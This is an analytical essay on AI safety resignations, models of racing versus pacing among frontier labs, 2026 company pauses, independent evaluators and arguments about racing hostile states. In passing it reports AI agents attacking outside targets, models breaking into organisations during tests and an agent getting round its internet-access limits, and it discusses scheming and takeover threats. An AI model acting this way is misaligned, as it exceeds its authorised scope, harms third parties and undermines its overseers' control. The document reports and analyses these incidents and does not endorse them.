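Coxon's warning got attention partly because of its timing. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that people had been warning about AI for years without much effect, and that the summer's incidents and breakthroughs had made the public much more willing to listen. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal. Another researcher who quits with a similar warning probably won't get the same attention. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI the following month, acknowledged that such announcements had become something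 of a cliché.

Coxon was also more persuasive because people who had stayed supported him. Nolan points out that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time senior staff still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Without that support, many people would have dismissed what he said about his colleagues' fears as the complaint of a disgruntled former employee.

But people who have worked at a company for years may have absorbed its assumptions. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the writer valued Robinson's account because he had joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers, and had come to think he couldn't rule out catastrophic risks. But the writer suspected that three years there had influenced him. Lambert goes further and thinks many people at the frontier companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch. He considers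 human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. Coxon is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but that doesn't show whether they are right.

Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left Anthropic in September could describe how the company made decisions that summer, but by the following spring could say little about its latest systems without help from current staff or disclosure by the company.

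Informed outsiders can sometimes change a company's position. After fierce criticism of its leaked draft bill, for example, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Under the draft, federal officials could halt the training of a dangerous model only by persuading a single court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks the planned changes don't go far enough, because states still couldn't halt training themselves. He urged people inside Anthropic to keep objecting because he thought it would probably work.

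### Have the departures slowed anyone down?

There is no clear sign that the resignations slowed either company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that by mid-November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and was about to go public, and OpenAI had new versions of Astra and Sol. This is unsurprising, because one or two people make little difference to the output of a company with thousands of employees and AI that does a growing share of its research. Many departures at once might have a larger effect.

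The clearest slowdowns came before Coxon resigned. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training over the summer while they investigated what their models had done. Nolan attributes this partly to the concern behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but the main cause was probably the incidents themselves, which would have alarmed any company. Still, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model than Astra on 28 August.

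Coxon's resignation probably made regulation a more prominent political issue, but there isn't much evidence that it changed a particular policy. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the day after his announcement, but it is unlikely to have written its proposals overnight. Pachocki had called for extreme caution a few days before, and more than 15 states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the July attack.

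There is even less public evidence on whether Anthropic and DeepMind filled the posts that Benton, Engels and Chughtai left, or whether any replacements are less cautious. Engels's offers from two other companies suggest that experienced safety researchers are in demand, so a company may struggle to find someone equally good. If so, a departure hurts the company more, but it also leaves more safety work there undone.

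Companies may be affected more by the fear of departures than by the departures themselves. In a conversation at Stanford after he left, Coxon said the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their staff don't leave en masse. If he is right, employees who might leave have some influence and could use it to demand more than lip service, but they lose most of it once they leave. Coxon also said he wasn't sure leaving was the right decision. He thought he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he didn't rule out going back.

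## Can a careful developer that leads afford to slow down?

The argument for helping a careful company reach AGI first depends on the company using its lead to improve safety. Suppose it is seven months ahead. If it stops for six of those months to test its system and fix the problems it finds, its r (the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives first) may be much lower than a careless rival's. If it instead uses the seven months to get further ahead, its r may be hardly any lower, in which case it matters little that the careful company won.

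### How much safety can a lead buy?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines a regulator who wants to limit both danger and delay. The limit on delay represents how far ahead the leading developer is, because waiting any longer would let a rival overtake it.

Gan divides the danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and by itself leaves step hazard unchanged, so it makes the world safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to reduce both.

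In the main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, as in Gan's model of safety research and spillover. The regulator allows 12 more months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. The regulator also wants to limit the chance of catastrophe to about 1% a month. Without new safety knowledge, the final AI model would be 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the company's computing power, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. But if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not meet both the deadline and the risk limit.

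Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a company can't know how useful its lead is until it has used some of it. Growth in computing power makes up for some of the delay. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that spent the first year on safety could then follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research.

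### Two companies that watch each other

Gan's regulator treats the rival as a fixed deadline. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let the rival respond. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

At every moment each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The model also has these parts:

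- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.
- If neither company is above the threshold, there is no danger. If either is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits for good. The risk may grow with the distance above the threshold.
- Each unit of a company's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together.
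- Companies value later profits less, at a discount rate δ.

The effective hazard, λ, summarises the danger of racing as a constant rate of disaster. If disaster struck at this rate, racing forever from the threshold would be worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing rate.

Now suppose that the two companies are level and exactly at the threshold. They could race forever, or advance together at speed g and stay safe, which is what pacing means here. For each unit of current profit, the two choices are worth:

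racing = 1 / (δ + λ − (α − β))

pacing = 1 / (δ − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that both companies give up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. If the danger of racing is smaller than that, at least one of them will always prefer to race.

Fudenberg and Koh construct their pacing strategy only when this condition holds. Under it, a company that is behind always races. The leader may race a little further, then stops until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. Once the companies are level, they race if they are already too far above the threshold. Otherwise, they wait for the threshold to catch up and then advance with it at speed g.

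A company has less reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless. The rival's capability keeps growing either way, so the company loses (1 − g)α in profit growth by slowing down, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β). This larger loss gives a second cutoff. The example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard λ | In the example | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
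| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

"Stable" means that neither company could do better by changing its own strategy.

With δ = 3 and λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 to each company and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both would be about 16% better off if both paced. Suppose one of them is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader can slow to speed 0.5. It loses its lead after 0.2 units of time, and neither company is ever in danger. But if the rival will go on racing, slowing down until the rival draws level is worth only 0.340 to the leader, while racing at once is worth 0.345, so the leader races. The danger is the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

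So in this model a leader can sometimes slow down, but only by giving up its lead. In return, its rival slows down too. This is a good trade if the rival is an ordinary company, but a poor one if the leader wanted to stay ahead because it expected the rival to misuse AGI.

The model also gives companies a reason to slow down early. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting would mean giving up years of growth, and its existing AI models would stay dangerous for much of that time.

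Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is constant at 0.9 and g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and endless racing is no longer stable. Both companies face the same threshold, so this is an argument for safety research whose results reach everyone. But when the danger rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as a company can race.

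A careful company should be more willing to slow down than the companies in this model, which lose only their own profits in a disaster. But that helps only if its rival can also be persuaded to slow down.

### Hidden progress

Pacing depends on each company noticing when the other speeds up, because the threat to start racing again keeps both slow. But companies often have stronger models in private than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, between developing a capability and releasing it.

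A company could then race in secret for a time L and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival noticed and started racing too. In the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive by their formulas only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time, because with a longer delay a company would gain by cheating. A delay of 0.61 is long enough to build a hidden lead of about 0.3, three times the lead in the earlier example. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because a company would not want to cheat even if it could do so unnoticed.

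They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay. Rivals would need to learn how capable a company's private models are, but not how it built them.

### Three companies and a common rule

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026, gives a more pessimistic answer. Three equally capable companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, from a third if all three are level to 55% if it is a year ahead of both rivals. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three have.

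Gan asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. A common rule that sets the same share for all three should accept the month if it removes more hazard than the discount rate, 0.25% a month. A racing company demands much more:

Nδ + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, δ is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the formula gives 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%. The first term, 0.75%, is three times the common rule's figure because each company counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. The second term, 7.5%, comes from competing for the prize.

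| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Months to complete development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The main result, in the last row, depends on some unlikely conditions. Computing power has to keep doubling every six months for almost six years, growing about 2,900-fold, while the companies use almost none of it to improve their models. Nobody outside the rule can be racing either. If a foreign rival would catch up in a year, the second-to-last row is more realistic, and a common rule still greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 75% to 47%.

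In Gan's model, more safety research has a limited effect while the companies are racing, because they use part of any gain in safety to go faster. If all three raised the share of their computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule, it would be about 4%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, better safety research makes a slowdown easier to sustain.

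### What if only one company holds back?

Gan also works out what happens if one of the three companies unilaterally cuts its research and the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even an almost complete stop by one company achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the company's own conduct. If its rivals had carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%, because a third of the danger came from the company that stopped. Its effect on the rivals lowers the chance by only four more percentage points. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

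A voluntary pledge by all three companies to follow the common rule would not hold in Gan's model, because each would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that a similar arrangement can hold. The results differ mainly because Gan's companies choose a speed once and can't punish a rival that cheats, while Fudenberg and Koh's can watch each other and respond. Real companies do revise their plans when a competitor releases something, so I think Gan is too pessimistic about pledges. But Fudenberg and Koh model only two companies, and five are harder to keep track of.

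Gan's three companies also start from the same position, so the model doesn't show what a company with a real lead could achieve by slowing down. People who favour a careful company hope it will have such a lead.

### Publishing every discovery

Gan's most surprising result is that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, so none could win the prize by getting ahead. Each company's research would also bring everyone closer to the dangerous stage, so each would have to weigh all the added danger against its own gain.

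The result requires every company to publish all its research immediately. A company that publishes a few months late has a head start for those months, and one that keeps some research secret has a reason to race again. A careful company that published on its own would presumably just help its rivals. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the findings too, which is a serious omission given how much Chinese companies already gain by following American ones. A rule that let American companies share findings only with each other might avoid this problem, but someone would have to keep those findings from leaking.

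### Where the model doesn't fit

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and takes many of them from the earlier models. Gan assumes the 50% research share and sets the strength of the contest so that three racing companies choose exactly that share. The model therefore shows what would have to be true if companies raced that fast, but it isn't independent evidence that they do.

In the model, no strength of contest gives the right share if development would take less than about 13 months at full speed, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having AI models in use. The first two conditions are plausible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the same stretch of development range from 9 to 18 months. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to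 10%, although the researchers were not estimating the risk of a full-speed race.

These failures don't mean the companies would slow down. If the contest is as strong as in the main scenario and development takes only 9 or 12 months, they spend the maximum 95% on research, and the chance of catastrophe is 77% to 79%. When the danger is 25%, a lower level that the model does fit, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. So the direction of the result is more reliable than any of its numbers.

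### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the argument for arriving first, since a company that stops while level with its rivals may fall behind them. But it also means that a company in a close race never has to stop, and close races are the most dangerous in several of the models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, level companies are the ones that can slow down together, so slowing down can make sense without a large lead.

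The companies did hold back several times later in the year.

| When | Who held back, and how | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped external cyber evaluations | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
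| September | OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got round limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope |

Three of these four decisions followed an incident. The GPT-6.1 decision is the most encouraging, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model. But OpenAI held back a product, which slows a company less in a race than holding back research, because the company can keep learning from the model internally.

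The pauses don't seem to have lasted long. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by mid-November OpenAI had new versions of Astra and Sol and had agreed to let METR examine what OpenAI called its largest reinforcement learning run to date.

There is no clear sign that rivals used the pauses to get ahead, but the pauses were a poor test. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in August, so neither paused while the other kept going. Two weeks is also far too short to show up on Epoch AI's capability index, where OpenAI had the top score that September despite its pause. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022, which let OpenAI reach the public first, is a better test because it lasted months and no incident had forced it.

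### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that AI companies improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had always tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety, but that investing in safety was no longer enough. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets outside their assigned task.

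He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment. He was not asking them to stop training models, and he wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation so that China would not overtake the United States in the meantime. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
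2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own but did not promise to slow down alone. According to The Irish Times, Altman had told OpenAI's staff a few days earlier that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Both companies seemed willing to pace if others did, but unwilling to go first. That looks a lot like the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's table, where racing and pacing are both stable and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. If so, a credible sign that a rival had slowed down might achieve more than Gan's model suggests.

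Elon Musk also endorsed the essay but had a different idea of pacing. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This could reduce misuse, but it would also lengthen the delay between developing a capability and revealing it, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

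*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) points out that Amodei published his essay while METR was carrying out the assessment that found Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. He had asked for a coordinated slowdown, so this doesn't contradict his essay, but it does show that the company most associated with pacing had not begun to slow down on its own.

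The speed-up may also have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research in Anthropic's own safety policy. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought it already had, based on reading the report and the policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat quotes him promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

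### Can evaluators make restraint visible?

The promise of outside evaluators has produced the most visible results. In mid-October Anthropic started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluating the company.

Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to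 employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators, but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later, weaker commitment, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, and he compares it to contract work.

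Pacing depends most on whether evaluators can tell rivals how fast a company is moving. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they may reveal little about its speed. But OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, and Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign.

METR did measure speed at Anthropic, in a project that began before the pledge. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid revealing confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

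That is a reasonable concern, and Fudenberg and Koh's argument doesn't require publishing the roadmap. A rival mainly needs a trustworthy estimate of how capable the hidden models are, and METR was able to publish its overall estimate of the pace. But the range of that estimate was so wide that a company could speed up considerably without being detected.

Better measurement may not come quickly either. Writing for METR in late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

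### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to four kinds of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

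The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI or require companies to publish the audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't change the speed of the race, because every company gains as much from speeding up with the accord as without it. Audits might still lower the risk by improving safeguards, an effect the model doesn't measure. They would help with pacing only if companies let the auditors reveal how quickly their private AI models were improving.

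The companies fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down would draw objections from antitrust authorities, The Irish Times reports. Gan argues that regulators could distinguish an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to sell shares to the public, which would give investors a say in whether either company slows down.

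By November Amodei was emphasizing legislation more. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) lists Amodei's five principles for new laws in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. He complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

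A legal speed limit, still only a proposal in early December, would be the closest thing yet to Gan's common rule. With one in place, a careful leader would not have to guess what its rivals will do.

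## Does the danger of a hostile actor justify racing?

An American law limiting the speed of AI development wouldn't bind a hostile state. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two years earlier, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If losing to a hostile state would be bad enough, even a careful developer might have to race and accept the extra danger.

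### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. His first example is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leading side could even defeat nuclear deterrence by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and greatly improving its missile defence.

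A dictator with that power might never lose it, because robot soldiers and police wouldn't rebel. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it. He therefore wants democracies to build a lead and spend part of it on safety. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at the most dangerous stage, while a two-month lead would leave it no time to spare. Afterwards it could enforce safety rules on everyone else, much as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons.

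Hunter Ash, who says he is about as far from an AI safety advocate as anyone can be, made an argument about deterrence in 2026. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, quotes it at length. Ash argues that rivals can deter each other with nuclear weapons because a country can build them without firing them, but that if AGI is as dangerous as safety researchers fear, building it amounts to firing it. A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds an AGI that works as intended. He thinks holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%, and that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce anyway.

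Some of Aschenbrenner's case has held up poorly. He expected electricity, not chips, to limit the largest training runs, which would have favoured China, but China is short of chips. His worry that China would catch up by taking what American companies had developed looks better founded now, given the scale of distillation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

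- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing, or soon will be.

### How likely must a hostile winner be?

The numbers in this comparison are invented. A careful developer that races has a 0.3 chance of causing a catastrophe but is certain to beat the hostile actor. If it slows down, its own risk falls to 0.15, but the hostile actor now has a chance q of arriving first. Let w be how bad that would be, where 1 means as bad as a catastrophe. The expected harm from slowing down is

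q × w + (1 − q) × 0.15

The expected harm from racing is 0.3. The two are equal when

q = 0.15 / (w − 0.15)

| How bad it is if the hostile actor wins (w) | Slowing down is better while q is below |
|---|---|
| As bad as a catastrophe (1) | 0.18 |
| Three-quarters as bad (0.75) | 0.25 |
| Half as bad (0.5) | 0.43 |
| Less than a third as bad (0.3) | 1, so slowing down is never worse |

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which racing is the better choice. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it, even though this also risks everyone else's survival.

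Both examples rely on assumptions that may be wrong. Racing might not guarantee victory, for instance. If the hostile actor has a 0.1 chance of winning against a developer that races, and w is 1, the expected harm from racing rises to 0.37. Slowing down is then better if q is below about 0.26. Slowing down might also reduce risk less than the example assumes. If it lowers the developer's risk only from 0.3 to 0.25, the cutoff for q drops from 0.18 to about 0.07.

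The most doubtful assumption is that the hostile actor's speed doesn't depend on what the careful developer does. Suppose the careful developer slows down, and q, the chance that the hostile actor arrives first, is 0.3 if the hostile actor keeps racing. If there is an even chance that it would slow down too and have no chance of arriving first, q is 0.15 overall, and slowing down is better for the careful developer. A follower that learns from the leader's models would also lose some speed when the leader slowed down, even if it wanted to race. The comparison also leaves out better security, which could lower q without anyone speeding up.

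The risk that China will reach AGI first is a much better argument against a long national slowdown than against one company's restraint. If one American company slows down, the others carry on, and a hostile state is hardly more likely to arrive first. The main danger is that a careless American company will win instead. A hostile state could arrive first if all the leading American companies slowed down for long enough to use up their lead, which is several months by most measurements. A careful company could still use the threat from China to justify outrunning its American rivals if it thought they were likely to let China steal their models.

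### What racing does to safety research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of what supporters of racing believe but argue that racing would still be a mistake, even for the winner. One of their arguments uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with two main quantities. The capability frontier is how capable a developer's systems are. The safety range is how capable they can become while the developer can still build and use them safely. Capabilities research advances the frontier, and safety research extends the range. A developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range.

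Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier is at 50 and advances by 10 points a year, while the safety range extends to 60 and grows by 5 points a year. The frontier reaches the limit of the safety range after two years, at 70. If racing doubles the frontier's speed, the frontier leaves the safety range after eight months and reaches 70 after one year, when the range extends to 65.

Developers can test for this, but the tests help only if somebody can stop when the results are bad. Carlsmith calls the ability to stop "capability restraint". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of safety research consists of tests for dangerous capabilities, audits for hidden goals, and control methods that work only up to some level of capability. All of it is much less useful to a developer that can't risk stopping. Aschenbrenner's plan has the same weakness, because it depends on a government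 being willing to pause near the end of a desperate race that it has just won.

Supporters of racing can answer that the safety range grows faster when the frontier advances faster, because stronger models give researchers more realistic systems to study and can do some of the research themselves. If doubling the speed of the frontier also doubled the growth of the range, the two would still meet at 70, but a year earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that researchers would have only half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaced it. Competition would also pull people and computing power towards capabilities work. Nobody has measured how closely alignment research keeps pace with capabilities, so this part of the dispute is hard to settle.

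They argue more convincingly about dangers that alignment research can't remove. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, they list misuse of aligned AGI, war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that leads to collapse, and people gradually handing power to AI because competition forces them to. If all five had an independent 5% chance of happening (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 23%. Preventing some of them would take laws, treaties and public debate, and faster AI progress doesn't make legislatures deliberate faster.

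Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would dominate everyone. A developer at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A big lead is hard to keep, because a rival can steal the weights or sabotage a data centre. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. These doubts reduce the harm of losing the race as well as the value of winning it. If a hostile state got AGI three months before everyone else and couldn't dominate anyone with it, w would be well below 1.

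### The assumptions turned against racing

Katzke and Futerman take the assumptions behind racing as given and argue that these assumptions imply a race would be disastrous for the country that starts it.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished, perhaps with conventional weapons or cyberattacks in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a significant risk of this:

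- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, in which case there is little reason to race them.
- It hides the project, which is unlikely to work when the project needs enormous data centres, a large supply of electricity and many researchers.
- Its rivals think they might win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Espionage is a problem either way. If rivals can steal the research, they keep up. If they can't, they have more reason to attack.

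Even without a war, a race could end in loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interrupt it. But a system that improves suddenly is also the hardest to control. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, so the United States might defeat an authoritarian rival but lose its own democracy.

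This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner because he accepts all its assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects AGI to bring a large but gradual advantage, though that person also has less reason to race.

The danger of war is the least certain part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they themselves find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But they think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, were visibly under way. They also ask how Aschenbrenner expects the United States to get that far without a Chinese attack, and how it would then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. He doesn't explain this in any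 detail. He assumes that Washington would want to use its lead for safety, although Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield asks whether people who feel they must race have checked that their opponent is racing. He describes two cases in which well-meaning people hurried to build terrible weapons because they mistakenly believed their opponent was racing too.

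Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, afraid that Hitler would get the bomb first, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt calling for an American project. But in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago, Germany decided against a serious attempt to build one. Its officials thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Belfield thinks the scientists' support for the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Soviet spies stole so much information from the project that the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after the war.

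Daniel Ellsberg went to work at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, in the late 1950s. Secret intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could retaliate. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, and he was so worried that he didn't join the pension plan. In 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet Union could have built many more and had chosen not to, which made Ellsberg doubt that it was planning to conquer the world.

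Belfield adds the example of the Soviet Union, which in the 1970s built the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because it assumed the United States was cheating on a treaty banning such weapons. The United States had destroyed its biological weapons.

He chose these cases to illustrate a danger, so they don't show how often people make this mistake. He also mentions errors in the other direction, such as an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build its first bomb. A related article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepts that some sprints are justified and recommends gathering as much intelligence as possible about rivals' capabilities and intentions.

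Szilard's choice also looks more reasonable from the standpoint of 1939, since he couldn't have known what Germany would decide three years later. Towards the end of 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up on the bomb, Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Hardly anyone followed him, and the scientists who stayed are harder to defend. Someone who joins a frontier company to beat a hostile state could avoid doing the same by deciding in advance what evidence would make them leave.

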